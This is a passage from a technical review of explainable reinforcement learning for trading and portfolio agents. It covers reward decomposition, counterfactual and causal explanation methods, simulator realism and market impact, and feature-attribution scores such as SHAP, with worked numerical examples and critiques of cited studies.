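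A chart with a dozen bars is hard to read, so Juozapaitis and colleagues also define a shorter version, the minimal sufficient explanation. It lists the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages, then the smallest set of disadvantages that makes each of those advantages necessary. Suppose the designers add a trading cost and a penalty for concentrated holdings, and selling then scores +2 for risk, +0.2 for concentration, −1 for expected return and −0.2 for trading cost. Lower risk alone outweighs the disadvantages, which total 1.2, so the short explanation is that lower risk mattered more than the lost return.

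The bars are only as good as the method that learned them. An earlier technique, HRA, updates the value of each reward type c towards

r_c + γ max Q_c(s′, a′)

which assumes that from the next step on, the agent will pursue that type of reward and nothing else. For a share, the return part would assume the agent goes on holding whenever that pays best, while the risk part would assume it sells next month to be safe. Keeping the share would get credit for both, though the agent can only do one.

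Juozapaitis and colleagues saw this happen in a small grid world with gold, treasure and cliffs. An HRA agent directly below the treasure kept walking into a wall until the episode ended. Its values for that move included the treasure and some gold, as if it could still collect both. Their method, drQ, first finds the action a⁺ with the highest total value in the next state and then updates every part towards r_c + γQ_c(s′, a⁺), so all the parts describe the same future behaviour. They proved that the parts converge to the correct values when the agent stores them in a table, but for neural networks they have only experiments. Amitai and colleagues found that people understood driving agents better when they saw reward bars together with COViz. However, Amitai and colleagues describe HRA as the architecture behind such bars, so the values people saw may have been wrong in the same way.

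Developers can also use the bars to find faults that a single Q-value would hide. In Lunar Lander, a simulated rocket has to land gently on a pad. To speed up learning, the designers give it small extra rewards for staying upright, slowing down and approaching the pad. Juozapaitis and colleagues found that the trained agent's decisions depended almost entirely on these rewards, even near the ground, where avoiding a crash should have mattered most. They also noticed large positive values for penalties, which can never be positive, and traced the error to the software that adjusts the network.

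Financial rewards often combine several measures. *A Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning Reward for Financial Trading* (2025) combines annualised return, a penalty for downside risk, performance against a benchmark and the Treynor ratio, which is return above the risk-free rate per unit of market risk. These measures overlap. A share that does well improves at least three of them, so a chart that shows each one separately may present one reason as three. The Dow Jones portfolio agent's only reward is the logarithm of portfolio growth, so it has no separate risk term to show.

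Portfolio agents also tend to use actor-critic algorithms, which train one network to choose actions and another to estimate their value. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, extended the approach to a broad class of these algorithms, so it works without a short list of actions such as keep and sell. The bars show only the agent's estimates, so it is useful to check them against simulated results. If the agent estimates a high return from selling but simulated sales keep losing money, either the estimate or the simulator is wrong.

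### When the action is an amount

The second-best action means little when the action is an order size or a portfolio weight. If the best order is for 1,000 shares, the second-best may be for 1,001. Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, look instead for a whole sequence of actions that stays close to the original and earns more. They measure the distance between the two sequences as

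D = Σ |aᵢ − a′ᵢ| / (|aᵢ| + δ)

where aᵢ is the original action at step i, a′ᵢ is its replacement and δ is a small number that prevents division by zero. The ideal answer is the path τ′ with the smallest D among those whose total reward, G(τ′), is higher than the original G(τ). Since nobody can search every possible path, Dong and colleagues train a new policy to make the average of

G(τ′) − λD

as large as possible, where λ sets how much closeness matters. They use TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, and subtract the distance penalty from the last reward of each run. Once trained, the new policy can supply alternatives for many past paths.

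The main example is an agent that sets the insulin dose for a simulated diabetes patient every three minutes. Over one hour, the original doses earned a reward of 12.8. An alternative set earned 13.7 at a distance of 1.13 from the original, equivalent to changing each of the 20 doses by about 6 per cent. The user can also fix the dose in certain states, for example by requiring 0.03 units whenever blood glucose is below 100 mg/dL, and a bank could impose a risk limit in the same way.

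Dong and colleagues tested the method on the diabetes simulator and on Lunar Lander. They generated several alternatives for each test path, ten in the diabetes tests, and counted a success if at least one had a higher reward than the original. For comparison, they ran the original policy again from the same starting state.

| Test | Success with the new policy | Success with the original policy run again |
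|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, one patient | 53% | 44% |
| Diabetes, three patients | 44% | 39% |
| Lunar Lander, one level of gravity | 81% | 61% |
| Lunar Lander, three levels of gravity | 82% | 50% |

The new policy did better in every test, but only slightly for diabetes, and the test sets contained just 18 paths for diabetes and 12 for Lunar Lander. Among the Lunar Lander paths where both approaches found an improvement, the new policy gained more reward per unit of change 38 per cent of the time with one level of gravity and 94 per cent with three. Fixing some of the actions could lower the success rate. When the lander had to switch off its engines at low sideways speeds, success with one level of gravity fell to 31 per cent, half the rate for running the original policy again.

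If rerunning the same policy often earns more, as in the second column of results, a higher reward is weak evidence that the new actions were better. The same problem could arise in finance. In a market simulator that draws new random prices for each run, at least one of ten reruns of an unchanged policy would beat the original about 91 per cent of the time, because the original has only a one in eleven chance of being the best of eleven similar runs. A client who saw the better run might think the agent had made a mistake. A fair comparison would use the same simulated prices for both policies, or average over many runs.

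The distance formula would also need care. With δ at 0.01, raising a purchase from 50 to 55 per cent of the portfolio adds 0.1 to the distance, while buying 5 per cent when the agent originally did nothing adds 5. The method would therefore adjust large trades and rarely suggest a new one, though both changes involve the same amount of money.

### The smallest change of policy that reaches a target

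Changing one action or one sequence leaves open how the agent would have to behave in general to do better. COUNTERPOL, the method that *BXRL* proposes to adapt, addresses this. It comes from Deshmukh, R. and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanation Policies in RL*, who look for the policy π that minimises

|J(π) − R| + k · KL(π₀, π)

where J(π) is the policy's average total reward, R is the target, π₀ is the original policy and k sets how much similarity counts. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, averaged here over the states the agent visits.

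KL divergence grows faster than the change in probability. If the original agent sells with probability 0.7 in some state, lowering this to 0.6 adds about 0.02 to the divergence, while lowering it to 0.3, a change four times as large, adds about 0.34. The method therefore tends to spread small changes over many states, which may be harder for a risk officer to read than a clear change in a few.

Deshmukh and colleagues found that the penalty could hold the policy so close to the original that it never reached the target. They therefore replace π₀ with the current policy after a fixed number of updates, ten in most of their tests, and continue the search. The penalty then limits the change in each stage instead of the total change, so the final policy may not be the nearest one that reaches the target.

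They also proved a link with ordinary training. Suppose R is the highest total reward possible. J(π) can never exceed it, so |J(π) − R| is just R − J(π), and since R is fixed, minimising the whole expression is the same as maximising

J(π) − k · KL(π₀, π)

The best-known trust-region methods, TRPO and PPO, do this by improving a policy in steps small enough to keep it close to the previous version. With the target at its maximum, the counterfactual policy is therefore the one that further training of this kind would have produced. A developer is likely to learn more from a modest target, because it shows which improvement would come first.

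The method came close to its target rewards in five standard control tasks. One Lunar Lander agent, which averaged a total reward of 50, descended slowly at first, dropped quickly halfway down and landed near the right-hand flag. With a target of 100, the new policy descended evenly and landed slightly further left. With a target of 0, it fell freely and landed outside the flags. Deshmukh and colleagues report that targets closer to the agent's original score generally took fewer updates, but there were large exceptions. In a pole-balancing task, lowering an agent's score from 368 to 250 took 1,340 updates on average, while lowering it to 50 took 108. Each update needs new simulated episodes, so the method depends on a simulator as much as COViz does.

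### Choosing which episodes to show

Since nobody can watch every simulated alternative, the choice of examples affects what people conclude about the agent. *Know your Trajectory* (F, Jay and colleagues, 2025) ranks whole episodes instead of single states. An episode's importance is the average score of its steps, and each step's score is the product of two numbers. The first is the gap between the best and worst Q-values in that state, which is large when a wrong action would greatly reduce the expected reward. The second is the value of the state divided by the value of the final state, which is meant to show how close the agent is to its goal.

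They tested this on a mixture of good and bad episodes collected during training. In Lunar Lander, the top five episodes by the combined score had an average reward of 207 and lasted 319 steps. The top five by the Q-value gap alone averaged 117 and all ran to the 1,000-step time limit. In Acrobot, where a two-part arm has to swing up to a certain height, the difference was tiny (68.8 steps compared with 70). The Q-value gap was a poor guide to which episodes were good, as it had been to which states COViz should show.

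F and colleagues then took the best of the top episodes, forced a different action at each step, and let the policy continue from there. In Acrobot, every alternative took longer than the original, and in Lunar Lander the alternatives consistently earned less. When they used the Q-value gap to choose the episode, some alternatives beat the original. They count this as a failure because they want to explain why the agent's path was the right one.

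The procedure deliberately picks an episode with a good outcome, so it is unsurprising that most changes make the outcome worse. We therefore learn little from the demonstration about the agent's ordinary decisions, and an investor who saw only such episodes would probably trust the agent too much. Episodes in which another action would have done better may be more useful for deciding whether to trust the agent, and a risk officer would rather see those.

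The method is also less useful after training. F and colleagues found that nearly all of a fully trained agent's episodes were similar in quality, which left little to rank, and they suggest looking for a few critical states within one episode instead. A bank would normally be explaining a fully trained agent. Many trading agents also have no final goal against which to measure progress, though an execution agent has the goal of completing its order.

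### What the simulator has to get right

All the alternatives so far come from a simulator. An alternative action often leads to states that the agent normally avoids, and the simulator has to be right about those states too, although there is usually little data on them. For example, a trading agent that always splits its orders into small pieces produces no data on how the market responds to a large order.

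Replaying historical prices does not solve this. *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders* (2025) describes two effects that a replay misses. A large market order uses up the best available prices, so the next trades happen at worse ones, and a limit order changes the visible balance of supply and demand, to which other traders react. Zhu and Cai also warn that a simulation that ignores market impact or execution delay can overstate performance, even if its data are correctly dated and it accounts for costs.

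In *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments*, Abbade and Costa (2026) measured how much one such assumption matters. They trained agents to trade NASDAQ 100 stocks in two simulators that differed only in their trading costs. One charged a flat 0.1 per cent of each trade, so doubling an order doubled its cost. In the other, large orders moved the price, and doubling an order quadrupled the cost of that movement.

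After tuning, agents trained with PPO returned 34 per cent in the test period under the flat charge and 25 per cent under the model in which orders moved the price. Agents trained with TD3 returned 24 and 30 per cent respectively, so the ranking of the two algorithms reversed. Before tuning, the TD3 agents' daily turnover was 19 per cent under the flat charge and 1 per cent under the other model. Abbade and Costa trained a new agent for each cost model and were not testing explanations. But a client who asks "what if it had traded more aggressively?" would get a much more favourable answer from the first simulator than from the second, for the same agent and the same day.

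Newer simulators do respond to orders. *TradeFM* (2026) presents a generative model of trading activity for "what-if" analysis. Inserting artificial sell orders lowers the simulated price, and inserting buy orders raises it. This tests the direction of the price movement, but an explanation of an execution agent also needs the right size, because the agent's choice between a fast and a slow order depends on it. Another option is to start from what really happened and predict only what the new action would have changed. Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) found in *Look Back* that such models are easier to learn when the surroundings are harder to predict than the effects of the action. That may well be the case for a small order in a busy market, though they built the models to train agents, not to explain them.

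### How the agent behaves after the forced action

Even a perfect simulator must be told what the agent does after the alternative action. COViz forces one action and then lets the agent follow its policy again, which matches the definition of a Q-value. If last month's return is still 2 per cent and volatility is still 30 per cent at the next decision, the agent sells, so the alternative is only one extra month of holding. The trader may have had a different alternative in mind, such as keeping the share for a year. With the figures used earlier, holding for one month gives an average gain of 0.5 per cent and a typical swing of 8.7 per cent, while holding for a year gives an average gain of about 6 per cent and a typical swing of 30 per cent.

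Amitai and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can often undo a single forced action, and suggest forcing a sequence of actions instead. Dong and colleagues let a newly trained policy choose every step, so their alternative shows what a different agent would have done. Each approach is a legitimate answer to some question, but only forcing a single action and then letting the original policy resume explains the gap of −1 between the agent's own values.

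Letting the original policy take over after the forced action can make that action look worse than it was. *BXRL* points out that a policy may choose nonsensical actions in situations it never visits, because training never rewarded it for behaving well there. If an execution agent has never been far behind schedule and the simulator puts it there, its next orders may be close to arbitrary. One way to check is to rerun the alternative with a simple rule following the forced action, such as trading equal amounts until the close. If the forced action now looks much better, the poor result came from what the agent did afterwards.

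## What does a causal model add?

A simulator shows what usually follows when the agent keeps the share. A structural causal model can estimate what would have followed in a particular month, by estimating how much of that month's result was luck and keeping that luck the same when the action changes. It can also make a counterfactual state more realistic by showing which other inputs would have changed along with the one the trader has in mind. Both uses depend on assumptions about the market, some of which no amount of data can test.

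### The three steps of a counterfactual

In *Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023) define a structural causal model by four parts: the variables of interest, background variables that stand for everything outside the model, an equation for each variable of interest, and a probability distribution for the background variables. Each equation computes one variable from its direct causes and its own background variable, or noise. The causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect.

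To force the agent to keep the share, we replace the equation for its action, which is the policy, with the fixed value "keep" and leave the other equations unchanged. This differs from looking up the months in which the agent actually kept the share. The policy keeps the share when markets are calm, so those months were mostly calm, and their results reflect the calm as well as the decision.

A counterfactual also has to take account of what really happened. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, set out the calculation, using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's names for its steps:

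1. Abduction: infer the noise from what happened.
2. Action: replace the equation for whatever is to change.
3. Prediction: recompute everything that depends on it, using the inferred noise.

### If the return had been higher, volatility would have been lower

With volatility held at 30 per cent, the keep-or-sell agent switches from selling to keeping when last month's return reaches 4 per cent. But volatility often falls when share prices rise. Suppose that it falls by one point for each point the return rises:

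v = 32 − m + u

where u is the noise. The return was 2 per cent and volatility was 30, so u is 0. If the return is now set to some other value m, volatility becomes 32 − m, and the gap between the two action values is

0.5m − 0.2(32 − m − 20) = 0.7m − 2.4

This reaches zero at a return of about 3.43 per cent, with volatility at 28.57. The required return is below 4 per cent because a higher return now helps both directly and by reducing the risk penalty.

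The noise term, u, matters in other months. If the return had been 2 per cent and volatility 33, u would be 3, because something else had made the market more volatile than usual. With u held at 3, the agent would switch at a return of 4.29 per cent, compared with 5.2 per cent if volatility were fixed at 33.

Both 3.43 and 4 are correct tipping points for the policy, and neither shows what inside a neural network produces the sale. The causal model adds a claim about the market, that a month with a higher return would also have been calmer. That claim assumes that returns affect volatility. Volatility might drive returns instead, or news might drive both. The same price records fit all three causal graphs, but the graphs lead to different answers.

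| Assumed cause | What changes | Return at the tipping point (%) | Volatility at the tipping point (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return drives volatility | Return | 3.43 | 28.57 |
| Return drives volatility | Volatility | 2 | 25 |
| Volatility drives return | Return | 4 | 30 |
| Volatility drives return | Volatility | 3.43 | 28.57 |
| News drives both | Return alone | 4 | 30 |
| News drives both | News | 3.43 | 28.57 |

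A trader who says "if it had been a better month" probably has the last row in mind.

### If the agent had kept the share

Suppose the agent sells and the share then returns 3 per cent over the month. The expected return, before any effect of the sale, was 1 per cent. Let x be 1 if the agent sells and 0 if it keeps the share, and let c be the number of percentage points by which the sale pushes the price down. The month's return is

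r = 1 − cx + u

If the sale did not move the price, c is 0 and the noise must have been 2, so keeping the share would have earned 1 + 2 = 3 per cent. If the sale pushed the price down by half a point, the noise must have been 2.5, since 1 − 0.5 + 2.5 = 3, and keeping the share would have earned 3.5 per cent. A simulator that draws fresh noise would give an average of 1 per cent in both cases. That average is right for judging the agent's rule, but a client asking how much money she missed needs the 3 or 3.5 per cent figure, depending on whether the sale moved the price.

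A trade's effect on the price is called market impact. Ma and Huang (2025) note in *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Finance* that trading agents typically learn from historical data in which their own trades don't move prices. This is equivalent to setting c to 0, which is reasonable for a trade of one share but not for a fund selling a large block. Zhu and Cai point out that c can't be determined from past prices.

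How long the impact lasts also matters. Abbade and Costa distinguish permanent from temporary price changes. If the sale pushed the price down for an hour and the price had recovered by the end of the month, keeping the share would have earned 3 per cent after all.

An analyst who doesn't know c can still give a range. Ma and Huang show that the price of Amazon shares jumped within a second of an order to buy 100 shares, and fell after an order to sell. They therefore train agents against the worst case among price moves that are mainly in the direction the trade would push. An explanation can use the same reasoning. If the sale lowered the price by between 0 and 1 point, keeping would have earned between 3 and 4 per cent. There is little reason to extend the range below 3, since that would mean the sale had raised the price.

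The equation also assumes that the rest of the market would have behaved the same way if the agent had kept its share. If other traders saw the sale and sold too, their selling was partly an effect of the agent's action. A model that treats their selling as noise would wrongly include it in the counterfactual month, when the agent doesn't sell.

### A causal graph drawn by hand

Equations with one or two variables are easy to write down, but an agent's surroundings usually have more variables. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020) ask a person to draw the graph and let the computer learn the equations. Their main example is an agent that plays a simplified version of the strategy game *StarCraft II*, with nine variables and four actions. The agent trains workers, builds supply depots and barracks, raises an army and attacks.

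In an action influence model, each arrow is labeled with the action that activates it. For example, the number of workers affects the number of supply depots only when the agent builds a depot. During training, the method stores the agent's experiences and uses them to fit each equation by regression. An experience in which the agent built a depot updates only the equations for that action.

To explain why the agent took an action, the method follows the arrows from the action to the reward and reports only the two ends of the chain. For a "why not" question, it does this for both actions and reports the differences. In one example, a user asks why the agent built a supply depot instead of barracks. The answer is that it was more desirable to have more supply depots, because the goal is to destroy enemy units and buildings. The method produces this answer by comparing the one depot the agent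 had with the three it would have had, according to the equations, in conditions that favour barracks. The answer omits both numbers, although they are the most informative part.

A similar graph for the keep-or-sell agent might show that selling shrinks the holding, which lowers risk. Without numbers, every sale would have the same explanation, "it sold to reduce risk."

Madumal and colleagues tested the explanations on people and also checked whether the equations could predict the agent's next action. Their procedure uses each equation to predict the next value of its variable, then picks the action whose equation predicts the largest change. With linear regression, accuracy was 94.7 per cent in *StarCraft II*, 83.8 per cent in a pole-balancing task, between 68 and 70 per cent in three other tasks and 56.9 per cent for a two-legged walker, whose continuous actions the model can't handle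 well. Neural networks were slightly more accurate, by more than a point, in two of the six tasks and less accurate in *StarCraft II*, so the simple equations were usually good enough.

The *StarCraft II* figure is well above the 25 per cent that random guessing among four actions would give. But the comparison doesn't include a rule that always predicts the most common action, which may also do well. The procedure assumes that the agent takes whichever action causes the largest change. This assumption would fail for the keep-or-sell agent if its actions affected only its holding. Keeping changes nothing, so the procedure would predict a sale every time.

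### Learning the graph from the agent's records

Few people could draw a reliable causal graph of a financial market. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (Yu, Ruan and Xing, 2023) describes a method that learns causal graphs from data with statistical tests. It draws an arrow from one variable to another if the two are still related after accounting for all the other inputs. In a small test environment with deliberately misleading correlations, the method recovered 99.3 per cent of the true dependencies, compared with 90 per cent for a neural network without the tests.

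The learned graph can only include effects that the agent's behaviour revealed. In a *StarCraft II* task, more workers bring in more money, but the learned graph had no arrow from workers to money. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the agent exploring too little in that direction. Similarly, a graph learned from an agent that has only placed small orders may show no effect of orders on prices, and every answer about a larger order would then be too favourable.

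*CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, replaces these tests with a faster procedure. Experts first choose understandable variables, such as the number of units of each type in a strategy game. The method replays the trained agent's episodes and records the variables whenever they change. For each possible cause and effect, it fits a set of regression trees that predicts the next change in the effect from the current values of the cause and all the remaining variables. It then compares the prediction when the possible cause is at its average with the prediction when it is one standard deviation higher. If the central 95 per cent of the estimated differences are all above zero or all below it, the method draws an arrow from the possible cause to the possible effect.

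This produces one graph for all the episodes. The same trees can produce a graph for a single situation, with a number on each arrow, so a user can ask how much one variable would change if another did. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the graphs could predict the agent's actions and measured how long the graphs took to build. FCI, in the table below, is the faster of the two standard methods they compared.

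| Task | Variables | Accuracy: linear model | Accuracy: decision tree | Accuracy: CausalXRL | Time: FCI | Time: CausalXRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balancing | 4 | 88.5% | 94.1% | 91.4% | 0.8 s | 0.1 s |
| Lunar Lander | 8 | 81.3% | 85.1% | 88.7% | 5.1 s | 0.3 s |
| Two-player Pong | 12 | 81.5% | 88.3% | 90.2% | 8.7 s | 0.5 s |
| Small strategy game | 14 | 75.3% | 80.3% | 86.0% | 7.4 s | 0.5 s |

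CausalXRL's gains over an ordinary decision tree are modest, and the tree did better on the simplest task. The test also left out cases in which the graph showed no cause for the action. CausalXRL predicts actions from their causes, so its scores can't be compared with those of the action influence model, which predicts actions from their effects. Good predictions also don't show that the graph's arrows are right, because a variable can predict an action without causing it.

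The arrows are causal only if there are no hidden common causes, meaning that nothing outside the recorded variables affects both a supposed cause and its effect once those variables are taken into account. Zhang and colleagues assume this because they consider their variables to include everything relevant. They also add the time elapsed in the game, since two things that tend to happen at the same stage could otherwise look like cause and effect. The assumption is fairly plausible in a game whose whole board is visible, though counts of units omit their positions.

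Even there, the graph depended on how strict the test was. When Zhang and colleagues raised the threshold from 90 to 95 per cent, five arrows disappeared. One ran from the opponent's barracks to its heavy units, although barracks produce heavy units under the rules. Another ran from the agent's base to its workers, which only a base can produce. At 99 per cent, three more disappeared, including the pair that represented a trade-off between heavy and long-range units. The paper uses that trade-off to explain the agent's strategy in one situation. A missing arrow may therefore mean only that the data were too weak to show the effect. Zhang and colleagues describe the graphs as surrogates for the policy's behaviour, not a record of its internal reasoning.

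### Which few actions would have made a difference?

A client who has lost money over a year may want to know which decisions were responsible. *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez, 2021) presents a way to search for an alternative sequence of actions that differs from the real one in at most k places and would have led to a better result, given the same luck.

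They need an equation that turns the probabilities of the possible next states into one actual state. They use the Gumbel-Max model, which Oberst and Sontag introduced for this purpose:

s′ = the state with the highest value of log P(s′ | s, a) + U(s′)

Each possible next state gets a score equal to the logarithm of its probability plus a random bonus drawn from a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution. The state with the highest score occurs. Once that state is known, the method samples 1,000 sets of bonuses that would have produced it. It then reuses these bonuses with the probabilities for a different action and counts how often each next state scores highest.

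These counts give a new set of probabilities for each step, specific to what happened. The remaining problem is to choose the best k changes, which the method solves by working backwards from the end. Let h(s, r, c) be the highest average reward obtainable from state s over the last r steps with at most c changes left. If a is the action really taken at that point, then h(s, r, c) is the larger of

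R(s, a) + average of h(s′, r − 1, c)

and, for the best other action a′,

R(s, a′) + average of h(s′, r − 1, c − 1)

Repeating the real action leaves all the changes available for later, while choosing another uses one up.

Dong and colleagues applied the same idea to continuous actions but dropped the causal model, so an unchanged policy could do better when they ran it again. A causal model prevents this because repeating the same actions with the inferred noise gives the same result. Any improvement must therefore come from the changed actions.

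Tsirtsis and colleagues applied the method to 73 people with depression, who each attended 10 to 20 weekly therapy sessions. The state was symptom severity on a five-level scale, and the action was the session's theme, chosen from 11. With up to three changes of theme, the average result improved by more than 3 per cent for only a fifth of the patients. For the patient the paper examines most closely, it improved by 9.5 per cent. The suggested changes replaced some sessions on changing patterns of thought with sessions on changing behaviour, especially when symptoms began to worsen. A psychologist who had worked on the original trial thought the changes sensible for this patient, which is encouraging but limited evidence.

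In a market, such a method would rely on hindsight. If trades don't move prices, the single best change to a year of monthly decisions is roughly to change the one made in the month when the price moved most against the agent's choice. The agent could not have known in advance which month that would be. A client should therefore also see what the agent could have expected at the time, or she may mistake bad luck for a bad decision.

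### Noise assumptions that data cannot test

Suppose a bank knows from perfect experiments that the price falls after 60 per cent of large sell orders and 50 per cent of small ones. Today it placed a large sell order and the price fell. Would the price have fallen if the order had been small?

Suppose that on 100 days like this one, the price would fall after a large sell order on 60 days and after a small one on 50. These two groups must share at least 10 days and could share up to 50. If the price fell after a large order, the probability that it would also have fallen after a small one is therefore between 10/60 and 50/60, or 17 and 83 per cent. Further experiments can't narrow this range, because nobody can place both orders in the same market at the same moment. The probability is 83 per cent if we assume that a large order never prevents a fall that would have followed a small one.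 That assumption seems reasonable, but it is partly about what would have happened after an order that wasn't placed.

With more than two outcomes, mechanisms that produce the same probabilities can completely disagree about what would have happened under a different action. Oberst and Sontag describe two mechanisms for choosing among four possible next states. Each draws a number between 0 and 1 and looks it up on a scale divided into four segments, one per state. The mechanisms differ only in the order of the segments, so they produce the same probabilities for every action. But after state 2 has occurred, one mechanism implies that a different action would certainly have led to state 3, while the other implies that it would certainly have led to state 4.

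State 3 is an odd answer because the new action makes it less likely and leaves the probability of state 2 unchanged. Oberst and Sontag exclude such cases with a condition they call counterfactual stability. The outcome may change to another state only if the new action makes that state more likely relative to the one that occurred. The Gumbel-Max model satisfies this condition, which is a good reason to prefer it to an arbitrary ordering, but the model may still be false. Tsirtsis and colleagues acknowledge that the usefulness of their explanations depends crucially on this choice of model.

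Another approach is to report the range of answers across all the causal models that fit. According to *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025), this range is often very wide, or even runs from 0 to 1, and the uncertainty compounds over several steps. The paper therefore narrows the range by adding two assumptions, one of which is counterfactual stability. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) keeps those assumptions and also allows for errors in probabilities estimated from limited data. It then looks for the fewest action changes that would achieve a chosen average reward even in the worst case.

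The Gumbel-Max model often understated how many actions had to change. In the icy grid of Frozen Lake, policies chosen with it had an average worst-case reward of −4.8, compared with 34.6 for policies chosen with the full range of models. A bank that relied on the Gumbel-Max model alone might tell a client that one different trade would have prevented a loss when, under another equally well-supported model, it would have taken two.

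More data only partly narrowed the range for the average reward. In a grid world where the true average was 333, the average range was 183 to 398 with 10,000 simulated paths, 241 to 389 with a million, and 249 to 387 with the exact probabilities. Most of the uncertainty came from not knowing the causal model, even though the extra assumptions had already reduced that uncertainty.

### Hidden causes and changing markets

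The assumption of no hidden common causes is harder to defend in a market than in a game. Suppose bad news arrives in half of all months and lowers the next return by 2 percentage points. The agent sells in 80 per cent of the months with bad news and 20 per cent of the others. Returns after a sale will be 1.2 points lower on average than returns after keeping the share, even if the sales have no effect on the price. An analyst who mistakes this difference for market impact would tell the client in the earlier example that keeping the share would have earned 4.2 per cent, instead of the correct 3 per cent.

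This bias can be easier to remove for automated agents than for human traders. If the bank records every input the agent used, news can influence the sale only through those inputs, so comparing sales and non-sales in the same state removes the bias. But the keep-or-sell agent always does the same thing in the same state, so there is nothing to compare. An agent that sometimes chose at random would make the comparison possible but trade somewhat worse. If people can override the agent, the bias returns, because they may act on news that is not in the record.

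Recording the agent's inputs doesn't show which market variables affect each other. The agent doesn't set last month's return or volatility, and news may well affect both. If it does, the third graph in the falling-volatility example applies, and changing the return alone moves the tipping point back to 4 per cent.

The relationships themselves can also change. In *Towards Causal Market Simulators*, Thumm and Ontaneda Mijares (2025) built a neural network that applies the three steps to financial time series. Its estimated probabilities were wrong by about 0.06 on average, but the test data came from two fixed equations that they wrote themselves. They leave to future work both real market data and changes of regime, in which a market starts to follow different rules.

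A change of regime would alter even the simplest explanation. Suppose that in a crisis volatility falls by three points for each point the return rises, instead of by one. The equation v = 36 − 3m describes this relationship and also fits a month with a return of 2 per cent and volatility of 30. The agent would then have kept the share at a return of 2.91 per cent instead of 3.43. Since crises are rare, an equation fitted to the whole price history would mostly describe calm months and would give the trader the wrong figure in a crisis.

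## How have trading and portfolio agents been explained so far?

Most published explanations of financial RL agents score how much each input contributed to a decision. A smaller group of papers turns the policy into a rule that people can read. No published method appears to find counterfactual states for a financial agent, although some work on hedging comes close to giving counterfactual outcomes.

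### Scoring the inputs

To explain the Dow Jones portfolio agent, Guan and Liu use integrated gradients. This method moves the input in small steps from a baseline x′ to the real input x, and scores each feature i by

(xᵢ − xᵢ′) × the average slope of the output with respect to xᵢ along the way

For the keep-or-sell agent, the output is the gap between the two action values, and its slope is always 0.5 for the return and −0.2 for volatility. With a baseline return of 0 and volatility of 20, the return scores +1 and volatility −2. With a baseline of 0 for both, volatility scores −6, because the baseline is now a market whose prices never move. Guan and Liu set the baseline features to zero, which is neutral for some of their four indicators. But the relative strength index normally runs from 0 to 100, and 0 describes a share that has only fallen.

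Guan and Liu then compare the agent's scores with those of a linear model fitted in hindsight. For each day, they work out the best portfolio given the returns that actually followed, and use a regression to find how much each indicator contributed to that portfolio's value. For the two RL agents, the average correlation was 0.02 to 0.03 with the same day's reference scores and 0.08 to 0.09 with the average over 20 days. Four conventional machine-learning models had higher same-day correlations but lower 20-day ones, so Guan and Liu conclude that the RL agents trade better because they look further ahead. But all these correlations are close to zero, and each daily figure compares only four pairs of numbers. The comparison also measures the agent's skill rather than the explanation's faithfulness, because a perfectly faithful explanation would get a low correlation if the agent relied on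 useless indicators.

When de la Rica Escudero, Garrido-Merchán and Coronado-Vaca (2024) wrote *Explainable Post hoc Portfolio Management Financial Policy of a Deep Reinforcement Learning agent*, they knew of only four explained portfolio agents, including Guan and Liu's. Their own agent divides money among five shares and cash, based on each share's opening, high, low and closing prices. They use its saved states and actions to build explanations with SHAP and LIME. SHAP takes the difference between one output and the average output and divides it among the inputs, while LIME fits a simple model to the agent's behaviour around one state. In one example, the agent puts 21 per cent of the portfolio in Apple, and LIME attributes much of that decision to Visa's high price and Alibaba's closing price.

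The paper then gives the example of an investor who sees that Alibaba's opening price raised the weight on Apple, remembers good news about Alibaba and trusts the agent more. This is a poor reason for trust, because the agent received no news and anyone can find a story after the fact to connect two technology shares. The paper leaves tests on real investors to future work. The scores for individual prices are also fragile. A share's four prices on one day are usually close together, so small differences can decide which one scores highest, and the most important of the four varied from share to share.

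Two papers present SHAP scores as a source of trust. In *Adaptive and Regime-Aware RL for Portfolio Optimization* (2025), a Treasury-bill spread and recent volatility scored higher than short-term momentum, which the paper takes as a sign that the agent had avoided noisy signals. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Factor Investment* (2025) scores the factors behind a portfolio, such as company size. But plausible scores are weak evidence unless there is a known right answer to compare them with. In hedging, theory provides one. An option's delta is how much its price moves when the share price moves by 1, which is also the number of shares needed to offset that move. *A Comparison of Reinforcement Learning and Deep Trajectory Based Stochastic Control Agents* (2023) found that delta had the highest SHAP importance for an RL hedging agent when trading was free, as theory predicts.

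### Four agents and four attribution methods

*Enhancing Transparency and Interpretability in AI-Driven Algorithmic Trading* (Portelli, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Malta, contains the most thorough check of such scores on trading agents. Portelli used four standard algorithms (A2C, PPO, DDPG and TD3) to train agents on the thirty Dow Jones shares, with data from January 2009 to June 2020, and tested them on the following year. Each agent observes its cash, holdings, prices and technical indicators, and outputs a number from −1 (sell) to 1 (buy) for every share. In the test year the agents' annualised returns were between 33 and 47 per cent, and three of the four beat the index after adjusting for risk.

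Portelli scored the inputs with SHAP, integrated gradients, GradientSHAP (a variant with random baselines) and saliency, which uses only the slope at the real input. The first three gave nearly identical importance scores, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.98. Bollinger bands, which lie a set number of standard deviations above and below a share's 20-day average price, were consistently among the top features. Saliency's scores matched the others less closely. When Portelli used each method's scores to account for 60-day returns, saliency's feature weights had rank correlations of −0.12 to 0.15 with those of the other methods.

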